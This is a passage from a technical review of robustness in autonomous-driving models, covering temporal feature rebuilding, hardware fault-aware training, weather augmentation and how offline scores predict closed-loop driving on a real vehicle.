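When all the cameras degrade together, another source of information is the recent past. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, add two components to an existing camera model. The first takes the previous bird's-eye view and the vehicle's own movement and predicts what the current view should look like. The second searches the damaged current view for information that fits the prediction. The result is

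$$f_{\text{rebuilt}} = f_{\text{predicted}} + \alpha\,\cdot\,\text{retrieved}(f_{\text{predicted}},\,f_{\text{damaged}})$$

Here each f is a grid of features describing the surroundings, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the current images contribute. Training always corrupts the current images but only sometimes corrupts the previous ones. The network learns to perform its normal task and to match the features that the clean images would produce.

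The researchers trained RESBev on five corruptions: fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the model. They then tested it on five others: snow, darkness, noise, blacked-out cameras and a third adversarial attack. The score is the area where predicted and real vehicles overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover. Each cell gives the score without and with RESBev.

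| Base model | Clean | Five trained corruptions | Five held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 → 33.3 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 → 55.9 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 → 43.1 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 → 47.0 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

The gains are as large on held-out corruptions as on trained ones, which is the strongest evidence here against the objection. But several of the held-out corruptions are very similar to ones in the training set. The third attack works much like the other two, and a blacked-out camera resembles a lost frame.

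The scores also depend little on how bad the damage is. SimpleBEV with RESBev scores 33.7 with one of the six cameras black and 33.8 with four black. One reason may be that most of the result comes from the prediction. When Zhuo and colleagues used the prediction without the current images, the four models still reached about 92% of their full scores on the corruptions used in training.

In a longer test, the researchers corrupted 50 frames in a row and fed each rebuilt view into the next prediction. LSS lost only about 2% of its score, so the network must be getting some useful information from damaged images rather than relying only on one clean earlier frame. For blacked-out cameras, the result also depends on which ones are dark in each frame. If the selection changes from frame to frame, the network may have a recent image from a camera that is now dark, but it would have none from a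 camera that has failed permanently.

On object detection, BEVFusion with RESBev scored slightly higher in fog (72.0 NDS) than on clean data (71.7). Fog shouldn't add information, so a difference of this size is probably noise.

RESBev reduced BEVFormer's speed from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second and increased its computation by 18%. At the lower rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres between frames, though BEVFormer itself accounts for most of the time between frames.

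### Computing faults: retrain or clip

In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to faults in the computer that runs the network. They worked with networks that are designed for small chips and store intermediate results in very few bits. A broken circuit in such a chip can leave one channel (a grid of intermediate results within a layer) stuck at a fixed value.

Their most successful method selects one layer for each pass through the training data and replaces random channels in that layer with stuck values, usually with a total probability of 5% or 10%. The stuck values don't respond to the input, so training makes no adjustment through them, and the rest of the network learns to work without the replaced channels.

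To test a network, the researchers stuck every channel in turn at every possible value and recorded the lowest accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Standard, no fault | Standard, worst fault | Fault-trained, no fault | Fault-trained, worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.6 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 54.2 | 22.8 | 54.2 | 49.9 |
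| German traffic signs | 98.1 | 95.9 | 98.7 | 98.0 |

Accuracy without faults did not fall in any of these cases. When the researchers raised the fault probability to 15%, this accuracy fell slightly on the small photographs, to 84.3%. Fault-aware training can also reduce the hardware needed to protect a chip. One way to protect a chip is to build three copies of each critical channel and use the majority output. For one network, limiting the worst-case error to 13.84% required triplicating 278 channels after standard training and two after fault-aware training.

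Zahid and colleagues compared fault-aware training with channel dropout, a standard technique that sets random channels to zero. The comparison tests whether training on one fault helps with faults left out of training. Channel dropout did about as well as fault-aware training against stuck channels, even when the stuck value was far from zero. When the fault was instead one image position stuck across all channels, which channel dropout does not simulate, it achieved between about a third and four fifths of the improvement in worst-case accuracy that came from training on that fault. Training on a related fault therefore helped, but the size of the benefit would have been hard to predict.

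Flipped exponent bits can produce enormous values in networks with 32-bit numbers. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a way to limit these values without retraining. The method runs the finished network on training data, records the largest value that selected layers produce, and adds a step that reduces any larger value to that maximum. In one example, a flipped bit changed a driving model's steering output from 156.58° to −46.47°. With the added step, the output was 156.91°.

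Across the tests, clipping lowered the share of injected faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in driving models. It added about 0.5% to the running time and did not reduce accuracy. The tests covered only faults in the calculations, with the memory assumed to be protected.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also flipped bits in stored weights, and treated any value outside the limits as an alarm. In three image classifiers, this alarm detected over 99% of the weight faults that caused a wrong answer, with hardly any false alarms. Faults in intermediate results produced more false alarms in two of the classifiers. The vehicle can respond to an alarm, for example by repeating the calculation or stopping.

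Clipping can't replace fault-aware training in every case. A channel stuck at a normal value never exceeds the clipping limit, and the features of a foggy image generally won't either.

### Robustness without faulty training data

The objection would matter less if a better architecture could make a model robust without training it on faults. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, using a BEVFusion-based detector trained only on clean nuScenes data.

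Their network separates what both sensors can measure about an object, such as its position and size, from what only one of them can, such as the colour in an image. One loss term pushes the shared features from cameras and LiDAR to match, and another keeps them distinct from the sensor-specific ones. Three branches then process the camera features, the LiDAR features and the two combined, and a router weights their outputs. If fog hides an object from the camera, the shared features from the LiDAR can replace the camera's.

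Clean mAP rose from 68.5 to 69.5. Averaged over all the corruptions, the detector kept 81.7% of its clean mAP, up from 77.4%. With a single LiDAR beam left, mAP doubled from 11.3 to 22.8. The network was not trained on these corruptions, but the researchers used them to compare design variants, so the test was not entirely independent of the design.

The same paper also trains detectors on a restricted LiDAR view, so readers can compare the effect of the architecture with the effect of training on the fault. MetaBEV is an earlier detector designed to cope with missing sensors.

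| Detector | Training data | mAP, 180° view | mAP, 120° view |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBEV | Clean | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| MetaBEV | Restricted view | 47.8 | 42.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | Clean | 36.9 | 29.6 |
| Ding and colleagues | Restricted view | 49.6 | 45.2 |

The new architecture adds 5 to 6 points when both detectors train on clean data. Training on the fault adds 13 to 19 points, and the two detectors then differ by only 2 or 3. For each detector, the paper reports the same clean-data score in both settings, probably the one from clean training, so the effect of training on the fault on clean-data performance remains unknown.

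Grace-BEV was trained with missing sensors but not with a restricted view. It scored 41.1 in the 120° test, much closer to the 45.2 of the detector trained on this fault than to the 29.6 of the one trained on clean data. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on a closely related fault can provide most of the benefit of training on the tested fault. Ding and colleagues did not report a test without any LiDAR data, a condition in which the standard fusion detectors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored practically zero.

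### What training cannot recover

All these methods help a model make better use of the information it still has. They can't restore what no sensor captured. Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. If S is the scene, X the degraded input and h(X) the model's output, then

$$I(S;\,h(X)) \le I(S;\,X)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training can teach a model what streets usually look like, but not whether a child is standing behind this particular van.

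The results without LiDAR seem close to this kind of ceiling. Grace-BEV scored 32.8 mAP, and a separate camera-only detector scored 32.6. Dropout kept the fusion model from doing worse than cameras alone, but the model gained almost nothing beyond that. A better camera network can raise the ceiling, which may be why MoME reached 42.5.

When every sensor fails at once, any correct detection has to come from earlier frames or from a guess. *ModalPatch* (2026), a module for detectors with missing inputs, includes tests that drop cameras and LiDAR independently with a probability of 50%, so both are missing a quarter of the time on average. Earlier frames also go out of date. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that RESBev can't predict sudden events, such as a car unexpectedly entering the scene. If the cameras fail just before that happens, the rebuilt view may show a clear road.

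Training on blank input can even hide the failure. A lane model trained on dense fog learns to output the average lane position. Similarly, a detector trained on blank input would learn to assign a low probability to an object at any given place. It might then report no objects, which the planning software could treat as an empty road. A model never trained on blank input might produce nonsense instead, which would be easier to notice.

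The model's own confidence is a poor safeguard. When Park and colleagues kept the most confident answer from MoME's three decoders, mAP on clean data fell to 33.4, because the decoders had learned different confidence scales. Router weights do not reliably reveal sensor failure either. Grace-BEV's average weight on the LiDAR-guided branch fell only from 0.81 to about 0.49 when the LiDAR failed completely, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the weight is not a calibrated measure of sensor reliability. A vehicle therefore needs a separate check on whether its sensors are working, and a rule for slowing down or stopping when they are not.

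## Augmentation aimed at expected conditions: methods and measured gains

Weather records show roughly how much fog, snow and darkness a vehicle will encounter on a given route, whereas nobody can predict which LiDAR will slip on its mount. Targeted augmentation uses these records to choose what to add to the training data. Real recordings of bad weather are expensive to collect and label, so developers usually alter clear-weather recordings and reuse their labels.

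### Four ways to alter a clear image

Simple image operations change the pixels by fixed rules. To imitate fog, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) reduced colour saturation by 40%, shifted the image towards blue and overlaid 2,000 faint blobs at random positions. Such operations need little enough computation to run during training, and they leave every object where it was. But this fog does not vary with distance, and the simple fog filters described earlier have the same flaw.

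AugMix, a widely used generic method, applies several random chains of basic operations to an image and blends the results, without imitating any particular condition. The original version also penalises the model when its predictions differ between versions of the same image.

Physical simulation calculates what the weather does to light. In fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from distance d is e^(−αd), where α describes the density of the fog. Scattered daylight fills in the rest, so a pixel with clear colour J becomes

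$$I = J\,e^{-\alpha d} + A\,(1-e^{-\alpha d})$$

where A is the colour of the fog. The densest setting in Foggy Cityscapes, a simulated foggy version of the Cityscapes street images, is α = 0.02 per metre. At that density, 67% of the light survives from 20 metres and 14% from 100 metres. By the visibility formula used earlier for LiDAR, this corresponds to a visibility of about 196 metres, so even the densest fog in this dataset is thinner than the middle level in *MultiCorrupt*.

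The simulation needs a distance for every pixel. If the depth map places a cyclist at 60 metres instead of 20, the formula leaves 30% of the cyclist's light instead of 67%. The simulation also omits other effects of bad weather, such as wet roads and the glow around headlights. Even so, *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which training on simulated fog improved segmentation of real foggy scenes and training on simulated rain improved detection in real rain.

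A learned weather model is a neural network that learns from examples what bad weather looks like. It takes a clear image x and a set of numbers z, which control the kind and strength of the weather, and produces an altered image G(x, z). Many such models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from the training examples. The model may also learn accidental differences between the clear and bad-weather examples. If the snowy recordings contain fewer cyclists than the clear ones, it may learn to remove cyclists when it adds snow.

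Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "heavy rain with wet road surfaces". They can add reflections and plausible street lighting, which simple operations can't. To keep the scene intact, developers usually also supply maps of the original image's object categories, depths or edges. But the model still redraws the image, so it may turn a van into something else.

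### When the label no longer fits

The training formula keeps the label y fixed while the image changes. If the generator deletes a car, the detector learns to report a car on empty road, and if the generator adds a car, the detector learns to ignore it. Lane markings are also at risk. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) cites an earlier diffusion method whose developers reported missing lane markers and broken road markings.

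Noguchi's own generator takes object categories, depth and edges together as input to prevent such damage. To test it, Noguchi changed the weather and time of day in 3,048 Waymo street images and ran an object detector before and after. An F1 score of 1 would mean the detector found the same objects both times. The main version of the generator scored 0.11, and an earlier method guided only by object categories scored 0.08. Part of this apparent loss may come from the detector, which can miss a car that is still there once the scene is dark. Without looking at the images, a developer can't tell whether the generator damaged an object or the detector missed it, so they can't assume the old labels still hold.

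Augmentation can make some labels wrong even when every object remains in the image. Noguchi's examples include labels that depend on visibility, whether a sign is readable, or the state of a traffic light.

Ruck and colleagues at the testing company Advai compared the realism of simple image operations and generative models. They used two libraries of simple operations and four commercial or open generative models to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear images. They then used three vision-language models to assess whether each result looked convincing and still showed the same scene.

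The judges accepted 95% of the images from Qwen, the best generative model, and 26% of those from the better of the two libraries. Simple operations came closest in fog, where the judges accepted 62% and 64% of the images from the two libraries. At night, they accepted 16% and 13%. They accepted 92% to 100% of real photographs, depending on the condition.

The two approaches also failed for different reasons. When the judges rejected an image from the better library, they nearly always complained only that it looked unrealistic. In 67% of rejections for Qwen and 74% for OpenAI's image model, they complained only that the scene had changed. Those rejections were about 3% of all judgements for Qwen and 11% for the OpenAI model. Screening can remove some of these images, but a training set of 100,000 would still contain thousands of candidates for removal.

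The acceptance rates are more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute scores, because no people checked the judgements and the judges disagreed considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99% of the real photographs but only 44% of the altered images, while the other two judges accepted over 70% of the altered images. The study also did not train any perception model, so it does not show whether more realistic images produce a better one.

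### Traffic signs in snow and rain

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared AugMix with learned weather augmentation on a dataset of 14 traffic-sign categories. They trained a small image classifier on 19,610 clear images and tested it in snow and rain at five severities. Every method except standard training added one altered copy of each clear image.

The methods based on learned weather use the same model G but choose z differently. The random method draws one z for each image. The "worst of ten" method draws ten and keeps the one that gives the classifier the largest error. The adversarial method adjusts z in ten steps, each time in the direction that increases the error. In symbols, the last two approximate

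$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z}\;\ell\big(h_w(G(x,z)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

which replaces the average over transformations in the earlier training formula with the worst case. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the highest severity, averaged over five training runs. "Severe" and "mild" refer to the strength of the weather in training, and a dash means that the paper does not state the figure.

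| Training | Worst snow | Worst rain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clear images only | under 70 | 57.9 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Random weather, severe | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten, severe | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial weather, severe | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Random weather, mild | – | 66.1 |
| Adversarial weather, mild | – | 70.2 |

Learned weather helped in both conditions, but the strength used in training mattered as much as the method. In the worst rain, random weather added 8 points when the training rain was mild but only about 1 point when it was severe. This may be because severe rain hides so much of a sign that the classifier can learn little from the image. A developer who matched the training severity to the worst expected rain would have picked the weaker version. For snow, severe training worked better, by 2 to 3 points in the reported cases.

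They also measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In the worst rain, this error was over 30% after standard training, 20% to 22% after training on severe learned weather, and 54.6% with AugMix. If the AugMix classifier was overconfident in every group, its confidence averaged about 84% while it got 30% of the signs right. Even an error of 20% is too large for a planner to treat the confidence as a probability.

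The extra computing happens only in training. Random weather needs one run of the weather model per image, while the other two methods repeat the work ten times in this experiment. Random weather was the fastest in measured training time and the adversarial method was the slowest. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend the random method as the best compromise because its results did not differ significantly from the adversarial ones in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, accuracy in the worst rain, the adversarial method was 4 points better (p = 0.016). A developer who expects heavy rain may find those 4 points worth the longer training.

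The gap between learned weather and AugMix probably overstates the advantage of targeting. The comparison omitted the original AugMix method's penalty for inconsistent answers and used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The weather model also appears to have learned from the same kind of snow and rain that the test contains, so these were not held-out corruptions. In earlier experiments with changes in brightness and contrast, which are closer to AugMix's own operations, AugMix matched or beat learned variation on accuracy.

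### From clear streets to real bad weather

Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch tested their models on ACDC street images taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions as in the RESBev tests and averages it over the categories.

The researchers first created matched pairs of images in the CARLA simulator by recording a drive in clear weather and replaying it with the same traffic in fog, rain or darkness. They trained a GAN on these pairs to turn clear images into bad-weather ones, then applied it to real, labelled images. They also used diffusion to make simulated images more realistic. Because diffusion can introduce visual errors and invented details, they blended its output with the original simulator image, relying mainly on the simulator image for vehicles and traffic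 lights. The final training set combined both kinds of generated image with images altered by simple operations and the original clear images.

The resulting model scored 78.57% on the real adverse test images. The paper lists 77.6% for REIN, the model it builds on, and 78.8% for a method that trains on unlabelled real images of bad weather. The researchers trained the segmentation model without real adverse images, but used 20 unlabelled ones from each condition to match colours.

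The comparison on the validation images shows how much each kind of training data contributed. All four models trained on the clear images, and the last column is the unweighted average over the four bad conditions.

| Added training data | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | Average, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Simple operations | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
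| Full synthetic set | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 75.2 |
| Real adverse images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.1 |

Augmentation raised the average score in bad conditions by about 1 point, with most of the gain at night and none in fog. Using real images of bad conditions raised it by nearly 4 points. The full synthetic set did no better in bad conditions than the simple operations it contains. Its higher overall score, 76.5% against 75.9%, comes from clear images, which the augmentation did not target.

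Shapiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in object detection. Average precision in bad conditions was 33.3 with simple operations and 33.9 with the GAN trained on simulated pairs. When they added diffusion to the GAN's training data, average precision fell to between 32.5 and 32.8. Real adverse images raised it to 39.1.

Images made with simple operations may look fake to a judge and still be as useful in training as far more elaborate ones, but this isn't always true. Ruck and colleagues cite a study in which generated driving scenes improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays helped little and sometimes did harm. A realism score doesn't reliably show which method is more useful, so a developer has to compare them by training on their images and testing on real recordings.

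### Driving models trained on blur and darkness

The most detailed recent tests concern models that plan a path directly from camera images. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such models on 12,146 recorded scenes. Each model proposes a path for the next four seconds and is scored out of 100 for progress, comfort and distance from danger. The score normally falls to zero if the path leads to a collision or leaves the drivable area.

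Most of their experiments use a planner that first learns to imitate recorded driving and then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards good paths. In the augmented version, a third of the inputs during imitation are clear, a third have moderate blur and a third have half the brightness. Both versions use only clear images for reinforcement learning. The two planners score almost the same on clear images, 91.02 and 91.05. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how many points each loses under nine corruptions.

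| Corruption | In training? | Standard | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Yes | 4.42 | 1.40 |
| Half brightness | Yes | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Motion blur | No | 2.82 | 1.25 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | No | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Random noise | No | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Fog | No | 2.63 | 1.99 |
| Rain | No | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| Snow | No | 5.30 | 5.03 |
| Overexposure | No | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Augmentation removed about two thirds of the loss from blur and over half of the loss from motion blur, which looks similar to blur. Snow harmed the standard planner most and harmed the augmented one almost as much. The average loss across fog, rain, snow and overexposure fell only from 2.61 to 2.41 points.

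The benefit extended to stronger versions of the same corruption. In one pair of planners, blur 50% stronger than the training blur lowered the standard planner's score by 12.4 points and the augmented planner's by 5.5.

Later reinforcement learning on clear images reduced the gain from augmentation. The augmented planner lost an average of 0.38 points under the two training corruptions before this stage and 0.84 points after it. A developer who trains a model further on normal data after augmentation should therefore repeat the robustness tests.

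Fu and colleagues also checked whether their planners had become robust by ignoring the camera, since fog can't affect a planner that never uses its images. When they replaced every image with plain grey, the augmented planner's score fell by over 40 points, so it was still relying on the images.

The same recipe helped two other driving models, though the gains differed greatly in practical importance. In AutoVLA, it reduced the average loss under the training corruptions from 2.03 to 0.72 points. In OpenDriveVLA, a model scored by the distance between its planned path and the recorded one, it reduced the extra error from those corruptions by 0.53 centimetres. The 95% interval, 0.17 to 0.85 centimetres, excludes zero, but the reduction is too small to be useful on the road, given an average error of about 33 centimetres on clear images.

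Fu and colleagues' final planner, DriveBase+, uses a larger vision-language model and adjusts part of that model during augmentation, instead of training only the part that plans the path. Compared with equal extra training that left the vision-language model unchanged, the adjustment added 0.16 points on average across clear images and the nine corruptions. Under very strong blur and darkness, it reduced the loss by 0.60 points. Under strong motion blur, compression and noise, the reduction was 0.06 points (interval −0.09 to 0.21), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

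These intervals account for variation in the choice of test scenes but not for variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The scores are also for paths planned on recordings, so they don't measure what happens when a fine-tuned model drives a real car and a change in its path changes the next image.

### Do the gains carry over to other conditions?

Answering this takes a test that keeps the training and test conditions separate. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) requires this separation in its benchmark, which applies 15 corruptions to ordinary images. Developers may not train on any of the 15, which they save for the final test. They choose between versions of a model using four other corruptions, such as spattered liquid.

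The researchers then tried an augmentation that looks nothing like weather. They repainted each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the textures but largely preserves the shapes, and trained a detector on both the original and repainted images. On Cityscapes, its average precision over the 15 corruptions rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its score on clear images barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.3. When they trained only on repainted images, the score on clear images fell to 28.5.

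The benefit was much smaller in real conditions. In the densest simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes, average precision rose from 18.7 to 26.2, recovering 42% of the loss from fog. On real recordings from another driving dataset, it rose from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night, recovering 14% and 12% of the losses. In rain, it rose from 27.6 to 28.0, but there was hardly any loss to recover, partly because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. Generic augmentation thus helped in conditions outside the training set, but the gain on synthetic corruption poorly predicted the gain in real weather.

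In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, published two years later, Mintun and colleagues offered an explanation for such differences. They found that augmentation helps most on corruptions that look similar to the augmented images. A method can therefore appear generally robust because the benchmark's corruptions happen to resemble the images it was trained on.

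Fu and colleagues' results from November 2026 largely agree. Training on blur helped with motion blur and did little for rain or snow. The 0.64-point gain in fog fits less clearly, though it may come partly from fog's similarity to blur, since both soften detail.

Adding motion blur, compression and noise to the training of DriveBase+ reduced its average loss under fog, rain, snow and overexposure by another 0.31 points (95% interval 0.15 to 0.47), about an eighth of the loss that remained, although the training still contained no weather effects. When the vision-language model was frozen rather than trained as well, the additions made no measurable difference to robustness.

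Fu and colleagues also tested the two approaches together by adding AugMix's colour and brightness operations to the targeted blur and darkness. On their development scenes, the average loss in bad weather fell from 1.84 to 1.62 points. But the score on clear images also fell, from 92.97 to 92.71, so the planner's score in bad weather stayed at about 91.1. A developer who looked only at the loss would have wrongly concluded that the planner performed better in bad weather.

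Testing makes it easier to judge which conditions are visually similar. Shapiro and colleagues trained object detectors on clear images plus real images from one bad condition at a time. For rain, snow and night, training on the matching condition gave the best result, as expected. For fog, however, training on fog gave an average precision of 44.6, while training on rain gave 51.1 and snow 51.4.

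The pattern held even less well for images from their GAN. Generated night images helped most in real fog, generated fog in real rain, and generated rain at night. The differences were mostly small, and none of the three generated conditions was the best preparation for its real counterpart. Images generated to represent an expected condition may therefore teach the model something else, and checking whether they work requires real recordings of that condition.

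## Tests on a full-size vehicle

When a model drives a car, each steering command changes the next camera images, which doesn't happen when the model is tested on a recording. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) uses the term closed-loop evaluation for tests in which the model controls a real or simulated car.

Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators, which simplify the weather, the sensors and the car. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They applied synthetic corruptions to the car's live sensor data, then retrained one of its driving models on corrupted images and tested that model in the car with real mud, raindrops and sun glare.

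### The car, the street and the corruptions

The street is 450 metres long and has a speed limit of 30 km/h. It has three curves but no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. Parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane, so the Passat has to steer around them. It drove at a fixed 20 km/h.

The researchers tested two driving systems separately. One is a small neural network, based on the 2016 design DAVE-2, that turns each image from a front camera into a steering command. They trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street.

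The other system, Autoware Mini, detects obstacles with LiDAR, plans a path around them on a map and steers along it. Its obstacle detector removes ground points and groups the rest into objects by fixed geometric rules, without a learned model. The LiDAR results therefore show how lost or distorted detections affect driving, but not how robust neural networks are.

The study covers 72 corruptions, 41 for the camera at five severities each and 31 for the LiDAR at three each. The paper's text gives camera results out of 42, but its table lists 41, which is consistent with the reported total of 298 offline tests (41 × 5 + 31 × 3).

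The researchers first applied every corruption to a recording of a 128-second drive on a cloudy day. For the camera model, they measured how far each corruption changed the steering command. For the LiDAR system, they counted how many of the original detections remained.

They then replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to measure how long each corruption took. They excluded from the road tests any that took more than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per point cloud, because these would have delayed the driving system. Finally, they applied the remaining corruptions while the car was driving, starting at the highest severity and moving to the next lower level after a failure.

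The camera's fog and rain filters were too slow for the time limit, so the study does not show how the camera model drives in synthetic fog. Some detailed LiDAR snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per point cloud, so the study added simple formulas for snow, rain and fog that delete points at random and are more likely to delete distant ones.

The LiDAR system failed at every severity of this simplified fog, but the simplified fog was harsher than the two detailed simulations it replaced. At worst, the detector kept 52% of its detections in the simplified fog, compared with 73% and 87% in the detailed simulations. Real fog may therefore be less dangerous than these failures suggest.

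### What the recordings predicted

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the recording results with the road results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the tests in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the camera model, the correlation between steering change on the recording and failure rate on the road was 0.56 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.64). For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61). Errors in objects' detected positions had a correlation of only 0.19 with failures, and the interval included zero.

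None of the camera model's five worst cases on the recording were among its five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most combinations of corruption and severity appear to have been tested in only one drive. Their failure rate is therefore either 0 or 1, and many tie for worst. Which five rank as worst on the road then depends on how the researchers broke the ties.

In the paper's full table of results, six of the camera corruptions tested on the road had an average squared steering change above 1 on the recording, and all six made the car fail at the three highest severities. At least nine of the other 30 made it fail at the highest severity. A large change on the recording was therefore a reliable warning of failure, but a small one did not show that the car would drive safely.

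The table shows some of the clearest mismatches. Steering changes are in degrees of steering-wheel angle, calculated from the mean squared change over all severities. The LiDAR figure is the lowest share of detections kept at any severity.

| Corruption | On the recording | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, high-pass filter | 18° | Collided at the highest severity |
| Camera, glass blur | 27° | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
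| Camera, raindrops | 51° | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 95% kept | Failed at all three severities |
| LiDAR, beams removed | 65% kept | Collided at the two highest severities |
| LiDAR, random points removed | 65% kept | Completed the route at the highest severity |

The high-pass filter, which emphasises edges and fine detail, changed the steering much less than the raindrops did, yet the car collided after 96% of the route. Chance may have played a part, since this was a single failure so late in the drive. Glass blur is a more convincing example because the car failed on three drives. The two LiDAR corruptions with the same worst-case detection loss are further evidence, since only one led to collisions.

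### How small errors grow

Feedback can turn a small steering error into a large position error. Suppose the steering wheel is off by 18°, the typical change under the high-pass filter. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a plausible value for a car of this size, the front wheels are off by about 1.2°. The car's sideways error after x metres is then roughly

$$y \approx \frac{\delta\,x^2}{2L}$$

where δ is the error of the front wheels in radians and L is the distance between the axles, about 2.8 metres. If the error always goes the same way and nothing corrects it, the car is 1.5 metres off course after 20 metres. If it alternates between left and right from one image to the next, the car hardly leaves its path. The mean squared error on a recording is the same in both cases.

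In a closed loop, the model sees the street from the car's new position after a steering error and may steer back. But a network that has learned mostly from good driving has seen few images from the wrong part of the road, so its next command may be worse. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cascading errors in models that perform well on recordings. Errors that cancel out may explain why some corruptions with a large effect on the recording did little harm on the road. Under histogram equalisation, which redistributes brightness across the image, the Passat's steering shook more than in any other completed test, but the car still reached the end.

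The effect of an error also depends on where it happens. The camera model's failures clustered at five places, three of them in the middle of the route. At one of the five, the car turned too little in a bend and drifted into the parked cars beyond it. The average error over the whole recording gives those few metres no more weight than a straight, empty stretch.

For the LiDAR system, Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect flickering detections. They saw parked vehicles disappear and reappear between consecutive point clouds. The recording contained five point clouds a second, so at 20 km/h the car travels 1.1 metres between them. If a parked vehicle disappears from the detections, the planner may start to steer into the space it occupies and have to turn back when it reappears. A few missed detections at the wrong moment can cause a collision, although they barely lower the average.

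The published measurements don't confirm this explanation. On successful drives, the system kept at least 94% of its original detections within 5 metres of the car, but the researchers did not report this figure for the drives that failed. False obstacles are another possible cause. Noise can make stray points cluster into objects that aren't there, and this figure doesn't include them because it counts only original detections.

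### Offline scores and driving in simulation

Simulator studies had found a gap between offline scores and driving performance years earlier. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reported that the mean squared error of a model's commands was very weakly correlated with how well the model drove in the CARLA simulator. Mean squared error identified six of the 12 models that drove best, while a measure that counted only relatively large errors identified ten.

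In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested more varied manoeuvres and found an even weaker correlation between offline metrics and closed-loop performance than earlier studies had found. They improved the correlation by over 13% with a measure based on the model's own uncertainty, designed to find the moments most likely to cause errors in a closed loop.

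*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) shows that a model can plan more accurately on recordings than another model but drive worse in simulation. On recordings, UniAD's planned path was off by 0.73 metres on average, while TCP-traj's was off by 1.70 metres. In simulation, TCP-traj had a driving score of 59.90 out of 100, compared with 45.81 for UniAD. TCP-traj was trained with help from an expert model, which may have taught it something that path error doesn't measure.

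Offline scores that estimate the likely consequences of a path seem to predict driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines the combined safety, progress and comfort score that Fu and colleagues used for their planners. Across eight driving methods, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving score, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. With eight methods, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98 for the combined score and −0.37 to 0.88 for the collision component.

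That study compares different methods in ordinary conditions, so a developer might use the offline score to choose a promising planner. But the Passat results show why they shouldn't assume that a corruption with little effect on recordings will be harmless on the road.

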